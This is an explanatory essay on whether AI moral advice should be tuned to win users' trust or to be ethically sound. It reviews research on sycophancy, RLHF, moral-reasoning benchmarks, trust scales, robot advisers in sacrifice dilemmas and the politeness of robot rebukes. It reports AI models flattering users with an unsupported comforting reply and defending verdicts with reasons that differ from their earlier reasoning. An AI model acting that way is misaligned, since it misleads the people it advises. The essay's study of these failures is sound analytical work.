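# Designing AI moral communication to be trusted versus to be right

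## What it means for an AI's moral advice to be trusted or to be right

Moral communication by artificial intelligence (AI) is what an AI system says about right and wrong, including advice, refusals on moral grounds, and moral rebukes, which tell someone that what they did or asked for is wrong. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already give personal moral advice to millions of people. Developers can tune the wording of that advice so that people trust and like it, or so that it is ethically sound. Often the same wording serves both aims. Problems arise when it does not, and they are worse because trust and liking are much easier to measure than soundness.

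Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend confided she was in treatment for depression. The user was worried about her and told three other people in their circle. The friend found out and has stopped answering messages. The user asks, "Did I do anything wrong?"

One possible reply is, "You were worried about someone you love, and you did what a good friend does by turning to people who could help her. Her silence probably has more to do with what she is going through than with you. It may help to give her some space and to be kind to yourself."

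Another reads, "Yes, I think you did. She told you something private, and it was for her to decide who else knew. You did it out of real worry, but you could have asked her first. I would tell her plainly that you broke her confidence and who knows now, and I wouldn't press her to forgive you right away."

Many users would prefer the first reply. It comforts them, but it also makes a guess about the friend's silence that nothing in the message supports. The second names the wrong and offers a way to start repairing it. It could be much warmer without changing its verdict, so the problem with the first reply isn't its warmth. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards that signal, and the shift compromises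 truthfulness, scrutiny or needed correction. The first reply meets all three. It is a case of social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image, even where no factual claim is at stake. The rule comes from a position paper with a pilot of only 48 items, and people will still disagree about when a correction was needed.

### Trust, trustworthiness and liking

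*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness. A system is actually trustworthy if it has the characteristics that make it worthy of trust, and it is perceived as trustworthy if people think it has them. Either can occur without the other. Engineers can build a reliable system, but users form their own impression of it quickly and from limited cues, and irrelevant features can mislead them.

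Likability, or how pleasant people find a speaker, is also different from trust. A patient may fully trust a brusque surgeon, and she may like a friend whose advice she would never follow.

Some philosophers object that people cannot trust a machine, only rely on it as they rely on a chair, because trust presupposes good will in the one trusted. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI systems as things to trust whether or not these philosophers are right. The dispute changes little for moral advice, because a chatbot's advice does not deserve trust if it does not deserve reliance.

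Researchers who study robots often measure perceived trustworthiness with the Multidimensional Measure of Trust (Ullman and Malle, 2019, *MDMT*). Participants rate how well each of sixteen words or phrases fits a robot or a person, and can tick "does not fit" where a word makes no sense. The researcher averages the ratings into four subscales, then averages pairs of subscales into scores for capacity trust, which later work calls performance trust, and moral trust. Researchers commonly measure likability with one part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for service robots and which asks participants to place the robot between two opposite words.

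| Score | What the participant rates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust: reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | 0 to 7 |
| Capacity trust: capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | 0 to 7 |
| Moral trust: ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | 0 to 7 |
| Moral trust: sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | 0 to 7 |
| Likability | dislike/like, unfriendly/friendly, unkind/kind, unpleasant/pleasant, awful/nice | 1 to 5 |

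The division into capacity and moral trust has some experimental support. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), the same two researchers gave 798 people scenarios in which a robot's behaviour became better or worse on one of the four dimensions. Each subscale detected the intended change, but the overall pattern fitted two dimensions better than four. Averaging all sixteen items into one score can therefore hide a difference between capacity and moral trust, as when people find an adviser highly competent but rather insincere.

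Both instruments are open to criticism. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University, checks each scale against thirteen points of good practice. The trust scale has ticks for eight of them in the entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), and the database recommends a newer version. The Godspeed questionnaire meets four, according to the entry *Godspeed scale* (2024). Neither scale's original publication reported a test of validity, which checks whether the scores track what they are named after.

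A larger problem, which better validation would not fix, is that moral trust scores measure how ethical the rater finds the adviser, not how good the advice is. A high score can be mistaken for evidence of good advice because the items include "ethical", "principled" and "has integrity". In the case above, the rater is the person who gave away the secret, and people are less likely to see an AI as immoral or unjust when they gain from its unfair decision, according to research that Everett and colleagues review. The friend, who has the best grounds for complaint, does not fill in the questionnaire. The scores also don't reliably show what people go on to do. In one cross-cultural study in the same review, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they shifted their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

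### How ratings enter training

Developers use ratings to train chatbots as well as to evaluate them. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then show people pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its main advantage is that the reward model can score far more replies than people could read. But the reward model learns people's preferences only from the comparisons. If most raters chose the comforting reply to the user who broke a confidence, training would make the model more likely to comfort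 the next such user too. Raters instructed to reward honesty may choose differently, so RLHF does not have to produce flattery. Approval optimisation is the wider practice of choosing or training an AI's replies by how highly people rate them. It also includes simpler methods, such as keeping whichever version of a chatbot earns more thumbs-up.

A critic who argues that a reward model has learned the wrong thing needs a standard of rightness that does not come from the ratings used to train the model.

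### Standards for calling moral advice right

Advice or a rebuke is ethically correct if its content is morally sound by a stated standard other than the recipient's approval. The standard must be stated because anyone who calls the comforting reply wrong should explain what makes it wrong. Researchers have used several standards, all of which have problems.

The easiest way to check an AI's moral advice is to compare it with the verdict of a crowd. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether the writer was at fault, so researchers can compare a chatbot's answer with the vote. The voters are better judges than the person asking because they have no stake in the quarrel, but their verdict still only shows what other people approve of. They have heard one side of the story, they chose to spend time on that forum, and majorities have often approved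 of things that later majorities condemned. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests that mainly check whether a model matches human judgements may miss the reasoning that real use would demand. Paid online surveys are also a poor check on chatbots if chatbots wrote some of the responses, which is now a real risk. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses gathered through recruitment platforms may be compromised, and one study in which AI was involved in up to 45% of submissions.

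Expert judgement is the usual alternative, and *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to use it. For this benchmark, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, some as small as whether to force down a bad meal that a friend has cooked. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to -3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviews each set. For the broken confidence, a model might gain credit for recognising that the friend had a right to decide who knew, and lose credit for advising the user to deny everything. An AI judge checks the model's reasoning against the criteria.

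The criteria measure the quality of the reasoning and do not require a particular conclusion. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. This scoring is fair to reasonable disagreement, but it means that a high score does not show that the conclusion is right. Across 14 models from 2025, the reasoning met an average of 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for weighing considerations logically.

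Chiu and colleagues also compared the scores with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and found no clear relationship. This is at most suggestive about how trust relates to soundness. With only fourteen models, the comparison could have missed a moderate link. The benchmark also scored the models' working notes, whereas Arena voters judge finished answers.

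Such scores depend quite a lot on how experts phrase their criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the 11,450 public criteria and judged that 44% broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good responses rather than one particular line of argument. After they had these rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that the models reason better than the original scores implied. That may be so, but more general criteria are also easier to satisfy, and an AI model picked out the faulty ones. On the revised test, a small model with about 4 billion parameters scored within a few points of the best ones, so the test may no longer separate good moral reasoning from adequate moral reasoning.

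Experts have other limits as authorities on advice. About 83% of the benchmark's experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and 74% were men. Being good at something is also a different skill from advising others well. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which players coached by top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers. These experiments tested only a word game, but nobody has shown that moral philosophers are an exception.

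In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, explains why the difference is hard to test. Models have been trained on most published moral test questions and the commentary on them, so they may be repeating good answers from memory. They can also give opposite answers to the same question when only its format changes. Haas and colleagues call the resulting risk the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as a model imitating the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

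Haas and colleagues recommend new, adversarial questions in which testers vary one detail at a time to see whether the answer changes when it should. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, so that detail should change the answer. Whether the lie falls on a Monday or a Tuesday should not. How a model produced a sound reply may matter little to a user with a single question, but it matters to anyone who has to predict the next thousand replies. Haas and colleagues concede that no test will remove the variation in moral norms between cultures, and suggest that evaluations may have to be culturally specific.

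A third standard is based on how advice affects the people concerned, including those who never spoke to the chatbot, rather than on its wording. Relevant effects include whether the user owned up and whether the friend was better off for it. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) scored a robot adviser for trust and likability, then added that advice might be better chosen for its ethical outcomes. This standard suits advice well because advice is meant to lead to action. Its main weakness is that effects are slow to appear and hard to trace to one conversation. They also depend partly on luck, since a user might apologise perfectly and still lose the friend. And someone must first decide which effects count, because reconciling a friendship may not be a success if the friend was right to leave.

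Published principles let anyone judge a reply immediately, because a company, profession or public body has already written down what good conduct requires. Outsiders can also inspect the standard and argue with it. But principles broad enough to win agreement tend to leave hard cases unresolved. "Be supportive" and "be honest" would both appear on most lists, yet they lead to different replies to the user who told the secret. Whoever writes the principles may also have their own interests. Everett and colleagues quote a critic who called frameworks such as the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

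Under the last standard, an adviser only has to treat like cases alike. Kilov and colleagues built a test on this idea to avoid relying on human answer keys or AI judges. They write that using one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity amounts to having students mark each other's homework. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added irrelevant material, such as an unrelated emotional story or an old chat history. Eight models then listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. The number of features they listed changed, but the meaning stayed similar enough to pass the researchers' threshold.

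That result is more encouraging than earlier work. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which incidental emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two findings are compatible, since a model can list the same considerations twice and weigh them differently. The similarity measure also has a weakness, because it compares texts by their numerical representations, which Zhu and Lazar warn are not sensitive to moral content. The objection to the standard as a whole is that an adviser can be wrong in the same way every time. Deciding which details are irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, though an easy one for most details.

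A stricter test, related to consistency, is whether an adviser can defend its verdict under questioning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) had nine models give verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. The researchers identified the type of argument each model used, posed the standard challenges to that type of argument, and scored whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient. A utilitarian and a strict defender of duties can both do well on such a test, and most of the models did. But on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model that the researchers could check defended its verdict with a different type of argument from the one in its own prior reasoning. The method may explain some of these mismatches, because a single AI judge classified the arguments and some companies release only summaries of their models'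 reasoning. Even so, a user may be persuaded by reasons that had little to do with why the chatbot gave its advice.

### Errors that need no moral theory

These standards can conflict, and philosophers are unlikely to agree soon on how to rank them, but some mistakes are clear without a ranking. Suppose the chatbot has already told the user that only she was in the right. That evening, the friend describes the same events to the same chatbot, and it tells the friend that only the friend was in the right. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a Reddit voter must all accept that at least one of these verdicts is false, though they may disagree about which.

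The argument depends on two conditions. First, the facts must be the same in both conversations. People in a quarrel leave things out, and an adviser that hears two different stories can reasonably give two different answers, so auditors who use the both-sides test hold the facts fixed and change only who is telling them. Second, the verdicts must be incompatible, which they are not if the adviser only tells each friend that she has a point.

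The chatbot has misled both people even if, as a moral relativist might argue, each verdict is true by the standards of the person who received it. Neither asked for a verdict that would be reversed if the other person were asking. Its unsupported factual claims can also be criticized without relying on any theory of ethics. The comforting reply attributed the friend's silence to her illness, but the chatbot had no evidence for that.

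A contradiction between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong, and an adviser can be consistent and still give bad advice. An adviser that told every pair of quarrelling friends to split the blame evenly would pass a consistency test every time, but it would also tell a woman whose friend gave away her secret that she was half at fault.

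## What makes people trust moral advice from a machine

An adviser could have any of the faults described so far and still keep its users' trust. Researchers have mostly used invented dilemmas to study what affects trust, because they can keep the story the same and change only the advice, the adviser or the tone. Most of these dilemmas are far more violent than a broken confidence. The results are a better guide to which features of advice matter than to how much people will trust a real chatbot.

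### Advice to sacrifice one person

Starr and colleagues asked people to imagine a repairman and his assistant checking the rail switches in a coal mine. They notice four miners stuck in a train with no working brakes or steering. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the repairman switches it to a side rail. There it will slow down and the four will survive, but it will kill a single miner working in a protective headset. The repairman quickly asks his assistant for an opinion. The assistant was either a human or a robot, and recommended either switching the train or leaving it alone. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions.

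In earlier experiments, people had blamed robots more than humans for standing by while the group died, and they had tended to blame humans less for standing by than for making the sacrifice. The researchers therefore had reason to expect that a robot advising a human would have to choose between recommending what people expect of robots and recommending what would bring the human the least blame.

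Participants trusted assistants who advised the sacrifice more than those who advised doing nothing, with average trust scores of 4.66 and 3.92 out of 7. The difference in trust held for both human and robot assistants. Participants also liked the assistants who advised the sacrifice slightly more.

Participants blamed the robot more than the human, and the evidence for this difference was strong. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the robot's blame at 4.16 for advising the sacrifice and 5.26 for advising inaction, compared with 3.30 and 3.39 for the human. The evidence that the advice itself changed blame was inconclusive, although the advice clearly changed trust.

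The two components of the overall trust score, moral trust and capacity trust, also showed different patterns. Participants gave robots much less moral trust than humans (3.66 against 4.55). But when the advice was to make the sacrifice, they gave the robot more capacity trust than the human (5.15 against 4.66). They seem to have found the robot more competent but less ethical than a person who gave the same advice.

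These figures come from a heavily filtered sample. Starr and colleagues recruited 555 people but analysed only 71 to 77 for each version of the story. Of the 370 people who read about a robot, 38.9% wrote that a robot is not a meaningful target of blame, and the researchers removed them. They also removed people who thought that merely giving advice is not blameworthy. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of blame but less so in a study of trust, because someone who thinks it silly to blame a robot may still have firm views about whether to trust one. Many chatbot users probably think this way.

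The earlier research suggests that observers will blame the repairman more if he makes the sacrifice than if he does nothing. So the advice that earns his assistant the most trust also exposes him to the most blame. It may still be the right advice, since three fewer people would die. But an adviser tuned to raise its own ratings would recommend it whether or not it was right.

Besides their caveat about choosing advice for its outcomes, Starr and colleagues write that their results are unlikely to be enough on their own to guide the design of ethical robots.

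### Where the same reasoning loses trust

Recommending one death to prevent four is characteristically utilitarian, since utilitarians judge an action by how much good it does overall. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, seem to have found the opposite of Starr and colleagues. In four studies with a total of 2,604 people in the United Kingdom, participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones and particularly distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice.

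The conflict mostly disappears when the dilemmas are compared. The first study, with 1,008 participants, used two kinds of dilemma. In one, the death is the means of saving the others, as when a man hiding from soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers do not find the whole group. In the other, the death is a foreseen side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room of patients into a room with one soldier. Participants gave their own view, read an adviser's recommendation, and rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect. The runaway train is a side-effect case, so the two sets of results agree on comparable dilemmas.

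| Choice in the dilemma | Advice that earned more trust | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Divert a train, killing one miner instead of four | Make the sacrifice | Starr and colleagues |
| Redirect gas or oxygen, so that one person dies instead of several | Make the sacrifice | Myers and Everett |
| Smother a baby, or crash into a motorcyclist, to save several people | Refuse | Myers and Everett |
| Do the most good for strangers, or help someone closer | Help the person closer | Myers and Everett |
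| Kill a colleague to stop a bomb from killing the others | Refuse | Myers and Everett |

The two papers agree despite using quite different methods. Starr and colleagues measured trust with sixteen items, and their assistant gave no reasons. Myers and Everett asked a single question about trust, and their advisers cited a principle, either that one should think about the greater good or that killing is just wrong.

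When Myers and Everett adjusted for how far participants agreed with the advice, the advisers who refused the sacrifice were trusted slightly more even in the side-effect cases. Starr and colleagues asked participants what the assistant should advise but did not adjust for the answers in their trust analysis. If they did, their result might also shrink or reverse. The adjustment matters more for explaining why people trust an adviser than for predicting the effects of tuning, because a developer who keeps the highest-rated replies is using raw ratings.

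Tuning an adviser on those ratings would make it recommend killing one person to save several in the mine and forbid it in the cellar. This advice could be consistent under the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers accept. The doctrine holds that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect, but not to intend it as a means. A defender of trust ratings could argue that they reflect this view and that it is a respectable one.

 

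Raters trust advice based on double effect only to the extent that they already accept the principle. Agreement strongly predicted trust in Myers and Everett's studies. In the side-effect cases, about 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice and 18% opposed it. An adviser tuned to win each user's trust would therefore give these two groups opposite advice about the same patients.

Trust also depends on the adviser's role. Myers and Everett's second study included milder choices, such as whether to spend a week building houses for charity or with a lonely, housebound mother. Participants trusted advisers less for recommending the option that would do the most good overall, largely because they disagreed with it. Only 22% favoured such options themselves. But in earlier research that Myers and Everett describe, people who endorsed impartial help seemed worse as friends and better as political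 leaders. This difference may be right, because friends owe loyalty and leaders owe impartiality. A chatbot is neither a friend nor a leader, and we cannot tell from trust ratings which standard it should meet.

The last study is the most troubling for anyone who hopes that people trust advisers for their good judgement. In its scenario, an armed man has planted explosives in a small company and will call off the explosion only if James, an employee, kills a random colleague, which would save five others. The 377 participants also read a version in which Julie replaced James, and one in which about 1,000 people would be saved. They then compared four advisers. One always recommended the killing, one always advised against it, one recommended it only when about 1,000 lives were at stake, and one changed its advice only when Julie replaced James.

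Participants most trusted the adviser who always refused and least trusted the one swayed by the change from James to Julie. They trusted the adviser who always refused more than the one who responded to the 1,000 lives, although on average they agreed with both about equally. This preference makes sense for someone who thinks murder is wrong whatever the numbers, but not for participants who thought that 1,000 lives should change the answer. Consistency alone cannot explain the result, because participants did not trust the adviser who always recommended the killing significantly more than the one who responded to the numbers.

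Myers and Everett conclude that good advice is not the same as advice that users view favourably. Developers who know that users distrust utilitarian advice may avoid it even where it is right. But matching users' opinions may not win their trust, because among participants who agreed with the advice they received, those advised by an AI were less confident that they would agree again next time than those advised by a human.

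### When people rate the advice as correct

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They judged the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

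This result is good evidence that GPT-4o's advice impressed people, and some evidence that the advice was reasonable, since 900 people would probably have noticed if it were grossly immoral. It is much weaker evidence that the model was right more often than Appiah. Ratings of correctness, like moral trust scores, record the raters' own opinions, and a small difference between two competent answers could easily come from something other than their moral content.

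People can rate the same advice differently depending on who they think wrote it. In one experiment in *Me vs. the machine?*, all participants read advice that ChatGPT had written, but some believed that it came from another online worker. Those who knew its real source rated it as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. Both groups read equally good advice, so at least part of the rating must have measured something other than its quality.

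Style may also influence trust. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those written by humans. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the model's style. The human evaluations came from university undergraduates, who may know what they think about a moral question but be unable to express it as smoothly as a language model.

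Raters who see one answer at a time also cannot notice a pattern across many. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that language models consistently favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". Any single "no" may look well reasoned, and ordinary users rarely compare enough answers to notice the bias.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed some of these problems. They used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column that appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised his answers, and gave the model a sample of his writing to imitate. In a pilot study, laypeople, business students and a panel of academics and clergy judged the advice without knowing its source. Given a direct choice, they picked the AI's advice as more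 useful 57% of the time. Laypeople showed the clearest preference, at 59.6%. The panel picked the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, but had so few members that this result is compatible with no preference.

Using experts is an improvement, because they are more likely to notice a bad argument. But they were still judging which advice was more useful, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. Appiah attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026). If he is right, such advice will do well with a broad sample of raters even on questions where the average opinion is mistaken.

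The main study randomly assigned 642 people to three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. The second group read advice from both, with the sources labelled, and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. The third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

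The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that people like AI advice more once they have read some. But the question also changed, which may account for part of the jump. People were first asked whom they would prefer to hear from, then which advice was more useful. The smaller rise to 53.7% is easier to interpret, because the advice stayed the same and only the labels changed. Hiding the source made the AI's advice about seven percentage points more popular.

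Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people engage with an AI's arguments before revealing their source, though they warn that this raises questions about manipulation. Delaying disclosure could help users who would otherwise dismiss good advice because of its source, but it would do just as much to get bad advice accepted.

### Warm and competent tones

The same recommendation can also seem more or less trustworthy depending on its tone. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested this with 447 people from a Chinese online panel, as described in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). Each participant chatted with a bot about personal stress for about six minutes. The bot was either warm and supportive, using emojis, or formal, logical and efficient. The participant then read a dilemma that involved either a life-or-death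 decision or harm without any risk of death. The bot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause harm.

The better tone depended on the stakes. When the stakes were low, participants tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy and more capable of moral feeling. When lives were at stake, they credited the competent bot with more moral agency (the ability to make deliberate choices and answer for them). They also thought it had more moral feeling, especially when it recommended the utilitarian trade-off. Zhang concluded that a bot's style has to fit the situation.

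This finding can help designers decide how a chatbot should talk. A person facing a life-and-death decision may reasonably want a careful explanation more than an emoji. But a chatbot can learn to sound serious when the stakes are high without getting any better at weighing them, and a user who takes its tone as a sign of good judgement will be misled. The participants were mostly young, urban and well educated, and they used the bot only once. People who had acted on its advice for months might care less about its tone.

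### Whether people follow the advisers they trust

*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people stop listening to a moral adviser once they have good reason to doubt it. It reports three online experiments with Americans, 1,593 of whom passed a comprehension check. Participants had to choose between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter decided whom to hire, and the stranger was better suited to the job. In the others, a prosecutor decided whose firm to raid and a health official decided who would get a place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told participants either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable, and the researchers varied what participants knew about the adviser.

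| Adviser | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |

Participants ignored advice from a convicted criminal, but an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals moved their decisions by 21 percentage points, about as much as an impartial human did. People also followed an algorithm's advice when they knew nothing about what it was based on, although the effect on final decisions in that experiment was only marginally significant.

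Krügel and colleagues did not properly randomise the comparison between the algorithm and the human criminal. They ran the human-criminal condition after the algorithm conditions, and its participants included a larger share of men. The difference remained when they adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes. Participants may also have had a sensible reason to treat the two advisers differently, since an algorithm that draws on many criminals' judgements could be less erratic than one criminal. The researchers also point out that a conviction does not prove poor moral judgement, because people often know what is right and do something else.

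The experiments measured how much the advice influenced participants and did not ask how much they trusted the adviser. This may explain why the experiments showed no general reluctance to follow algorithms, whereas Myers and Everett found that people say they trust artificial advisers less. As in the earlier cross-cultural study, people can express doubts about an adviser and still be swayed by it, perhaps without noticing. About three quarters of Krügel and colleagues' participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, but more than half thought that most other participants would not have.

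Liking an AI adviser doesn't reliably predict whether people will follow its advice. Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran four experiments on this for her doctorate at Georgia Tech. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answers to match it. This finding is only a correlation, and it may not apply to moral questions. But in a second experiment on moral judgements, including what to do when a restaurant undercharges for a meal, participants liked the humanlike voice better but listened to the robotic one more.

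Scott-Sharoni attributes this pattern to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. The pattern was weaker in her most realistic experiment, a simulated drive in a self-driving car, where participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent. Still, a developer who chose the voice with the higher likability score for the restaurant problem would have picked the one people were less inclined to follow. That choice would do harm if the voice advised telling the waiter about the mistake, though it would help if the advice was to keep quiet and leave.

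## How harsh a machine's moral rebuke may be

The advisers in those experiments answered moral questions, but a moral rebuke may go to someone who never asked one. Researchers who study how robots should word rebukes mostly draw on politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in a 1987 book.

The theory starts from "face", the self-image that people want to keep up in front of others. It includes the wish to be respected and approved of (positive face) and the wish to act without imposition (negative face). A remark that damages either one carries face threat. Rebukes mainly threaten positive face because they express disapproval. Refusals also threaten negative face because they stop people from doing what they planned. Speakers can soften the threat, but this often makes the message somewhat less clear.

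The theory describes four broad strategies. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) gives one rebuke for each, for a robot to use after its human teammate, Riley, asks it to do something wrong.

| Strategy | How it works | The robot's rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | Says plainly what the speaker means | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." |
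| Positive politeness | Appeals to closeness and belonging | Calls Riley "friend", then asks, "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" |
| Negative politeness | Apologises, stays formal and defers to rules | Says sorry, then reminds Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things" |
| Off record | Hints, so that the criticism is never stated | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." |

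In theory, the face threat falls from the top of the table to the bottom.

### Matching the rebuke to the wrong

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that the face threat in a robot's rebuke should be proportional to how bad the request is. They showed 58 Americans videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves the room. The other then asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replies with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or an open rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

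Participants found the open rebuke much too harsh for the hint and about right for the wallet. They may also have found the question too soft for the wallet, though the evidence for this was weaker. The robot's likability clearly fell only when it openly rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Jackson and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of less face threat.

That is good advice for keeping a robot likable, but a developer who tuned rebukes on likability would learn only when the robot was too harsh, not when it was too soft. The researchers themselves worry that a very polite refusal of a flagrantly immoral request may seem to condone the request.

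### Varying severity while staying direct

Mott, Fanganello and Williams tested all four strategies. Their 31 participants, recruited at an engineering university, played Riley, who is building a circuit with a human teammate, Sam, and a robot. The robot keeps the time and can look up the codes the two use to collect their pay. While Sam is in the restroom, Riley asks the robot to do one of four things: hand over Sam's paycode, take five minutes off the team's time, agree that Sam is unqualified, or play a harmless prank by pretending not to recognise Sam. Each participant heard all four rebukes in response to each kind of request.

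After each exchange, participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the request was and how harsh the reply was. They also rated whether the harshness fitted the wrong, and how appropriate, natural and likely to be effective the reply was. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, later repeated the experiment with 200 people online, who each watched four of the exchanges in videos of about ten seconds. They rated the paycode request as the most wrong (6.52) and the prank as the least (3.57), with cheating and insulting Sam about equal in between (5.18 and 5.16). Their average ratings of the replies were:

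| Reply | Harshness | Fit with the wrong (4 = about right, lower = too polite) | Likely effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | 3.83 | 3.75 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Positive politeness | 3.18 | 3.39 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Negative politeness | 2.25 | 2.90 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Off record | 3.13 | 3.35 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

In both experiments, participants expected the two direct replies, a blunt one and a formal apology, to work better than the two indirect ones. They agreed that the formal apology was the most appropriate reply, but also rated it the furthest below the harshness the request deserved. People seem to find a robot's rebuke most appropriate when it is milder than the wrong deserves. A developer who asked only about appropriateness would use the formal apology for every request, including an attempt to get at a colleague's pay.

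The 2024 paper recommends "bounded proportionality", a rule that the severity of a rebuke should vary with the wrong but its language should always be direct. The robot would be blunt about requests that could cause material harm and formal about social slights. The students' ratings gave this some support. They found the blunt and formal replies to the paycode request about equally appropriate (5.77 and 5.87), but for the insult they rated the blunt reply 4.45 and the formal one 5.68.

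The replication by Mott, Smith and colleagues mainly supports the part of the rule about being direct, although they present it as stronger evidence for the whole rule. They found moderate evidence that the most effective reply did not depend on the request, and inconclusive evidence about whether the most appropriate reply did. The replication does give some support for varying severity. On average, participants found the same four replies too polite for the paycode request (2.83) and about right for the prank (3.88), as one would expect if people think worse acts deserve harsher words.

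The case against indirect language also has a weakness, because each strategy was tested with only one script. Positive politeness can be friendly, but the script for it was sarcastic, and the researchers themselves call it passive-aggressive. Neither experiment tested a rebuke that was both warm and a clear refusal.

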